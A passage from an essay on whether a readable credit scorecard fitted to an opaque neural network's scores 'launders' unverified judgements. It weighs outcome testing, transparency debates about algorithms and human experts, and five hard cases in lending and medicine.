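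| Network that predicts sexual orientation from dating photographs | No | Weak as evidence about biology: it uses grooming and photo conventions |

The lender's card resembles the new checkerboard until someone compares it with repayments. Its connection to repayments depends on how well the card matches the network and how well the network predicts repayments. High fidelity is evidence only that the card matches the network.

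Sullivan makes an exception for models when people know only their inputs and outputs, because such models offer little understanding. A lender that deletes its network and all its documentation puts itself in this position, since it keeps only the old applications and their scores.

One could object that a lender needs predictions rather than understanding. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions Sullivan's comparison with simple models like Schelling's and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological, meaning they describe patterns without showing what produces them. Scorecards fit that description well, and a test on the repayments of similar applicants may be all the evidence a lender needs to use one for prediction. But a lender that tells someone they are a bad risk because they rent is also claiming to explain the risk.

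### Can people contest the number anyway?

A defender of the card could reply that it shows the €40, so anyone can dispute the charge, wherever it came from. Rudin likewise argues that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model. This is a good reply when a number looks wrong, as a charge for living in one postcode would, but few people would think to question a charge for renting.

Anyone who questions the penalty for renting will need evidence. An applicant may argue that renters repay as well as anyone else, and the lender may point to the scorecard. Only repayment records can settle the matter, and the lender holds them. It helps the applicant to know whether the penalty was fitted to a network's scores, because then the only evidence for it is the evidence that supported the network. A penalty fitted to thousands of loans would already have some evidence of its own.

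### Does the source matter if someone tests the result?

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of experiments, and the daydream doesn't count against it. Philosophers of science distinguish between the discovery of an idea and its justification. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't matter that a network suggested the penalty for renting, as long as repayment data confirmed it. Sullivan similarly treats Deep Patient as a source of hypotheses for clinical trials and long-term studies.

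Testing the distilled card against actual repayments is the best answer to the accusation of laundering, provided the test is a good one. If the network learned from the same loans used in the test, its scores partly reflect their chance outcomes, and the card will look better than it is. An analyst can easily miss this problem because the card was fitted to the network's scores, not to repayments.

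A test of the whole card can also miss a fault in one line. In the postcode example, even a perfect card has a typical error of about €500 because of chance, and the false charge for renting raises it only to about €501.30. No lender would notice the difference, so the card would pass. Testing the charge itself would take thousands of loans.

When tests are weak, the source of a hypothesis still matters. Suppose 10% of one source's hypotheses are true and 30% of another's, and a test confirms 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. A confirmed hypothesis from the first source is true 64% of the time, and one from the second 87%. If the test confirmed only 0.1% of false hypotheses, both figures would be about 99% or higher. So a lender can disregard where its hypotheses came from if it has a great deal of repayment data, but not if it has only 20 defaulters.

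### Are human experts any easier to see through?

People have long built scorecards from expert judgement, which is also opaque. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. People explain their decisions by giving reasons, which often differ from what actually caused the decision. Zerilli and colleagues therefore think algorithms should have to give the same everyday kind of reasons, rather than an account of their inner workings. Young (2022) reports on psychological research by Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand explanations from algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions.

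Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max. In everyday terms, the plane's control system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That explanation omits what engineers needed to know, which is that the design relied heavily on a single sensor that had failed. People can inspect and change an algorithm's design much more easily than a brain's, so they are more responsible for it. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that some networks rely on combinations of inputs that correspond to no everyday reason.

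In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill agrees that algorithms need more transparency but denies that this is a double standard. Human minds are opaque in ways that are stable and similar from person to person, whereas opaque algorithms differ from each other, change quickly and may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before. Applying the same standard to both therefore requires more transparency from algorithms.

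This debate is mostly about who makes decisions, but the lender's question is about who supplies labels. The same standard can apply to labels from people and from networks. If loan officers had rated the past applicants and nobody had compared their ratings with repayments, the scorecard would be just as weakly tied to actual outcomes. The charge of laundering therefore applies to experts' untested opinions that end up in a scorecard, as well as to the network's output. Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument also gives the lender a reason to keep its network, because an auditor can test it on thousands of invented applicants, far more than a loan officer would agree to assess.

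### Five hard cases

Suppose a lender publishes its scorecard with a note that it was fitted to a network's scores and that nobody has compared it with repayments. This isn't laundering, because people know what they are relying on, but they have no more reason to believe the scorecard's estimates than the network's. The scorecard might be good enough to decide which applications a loan officer reads first, but it isn't good enough to refuse people. If the note appears only in a file that applicants can't see, the accusation of laundering still holds for them.

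**An undisclosed teacher and a good outcome test.** The outcome test justifies people's trust in the card, although they are mistaken about why it deserves that trust. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned similarly about Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had referred to a COMPAS score. It upheld the sentence because independent factors supported it, and Rubel and colleagues conclude that the court avoided agency laundering. The lender's secrecy would still matter for any line of the card or group of borrowers with too few loans to test. Lying to someone who asked about the teacher would also be wrong in itself.

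Suppose a lender's neural network shapes the training data only by choosing who gets a loan. The default rate would be 5% for employed applicants, 5% for self-employed applicants with savings, and 20% for self-employed applicants without savings. Half of the self-employed have savings, so their overall rate would be 12.5%. Among the self-employed, the network approves only those with savings. The lender then replaces the network with a scorecard that is fitted to the repayment records and doesn't use savings. In those records, employed and self-employed borrowers both default 5% of the time, so the scorecard treats the two groups alike and approves everyone in both.

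Every record is real and the network made no mistakes, yet the card underestimates the risk of self-employed applicants by more than half. A test on past borrowers would not reveal this error, but lending to some applicants at random would. If the lender advertises the card as "based on real repayments" without saying that a network picked the borrowers, this is laundering, and it is harder to detect than a false label.

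Suppose a hospital fits a score to three doctors' opinions about which patients are in danger. This usually isn't laundering, because people already trust doctors and don't trust the score any more than they would the panel. It becomes laundering if the hospital says the score came from patients' outcomes. A panel has an advantage over a network because a majority vote can correct one doctor's mistake. If each doctor is wrong about 10% of patients and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about only 2.8%, while asking the same network three times changes nothing. But doctors who trained together may share mistakes, and their agreement would make the score look more reliable than it is. The hospital still needs to compare the score with what happened to the patients, just as it would if a network had supplied the opinions.

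A lender publishes a card that charges €100 for living in one postcode, discloses that a network supplied the figure, and receives no complaints. This isn't laundering, because the lender has hidden nothing, but the charge is still unjustified and the lender is responsible for it. Perhaps each reader assumed that someone else had checked the card. The lender could prevent this by naming a person who must justify each line with evidence from repayments before the card goes into use.
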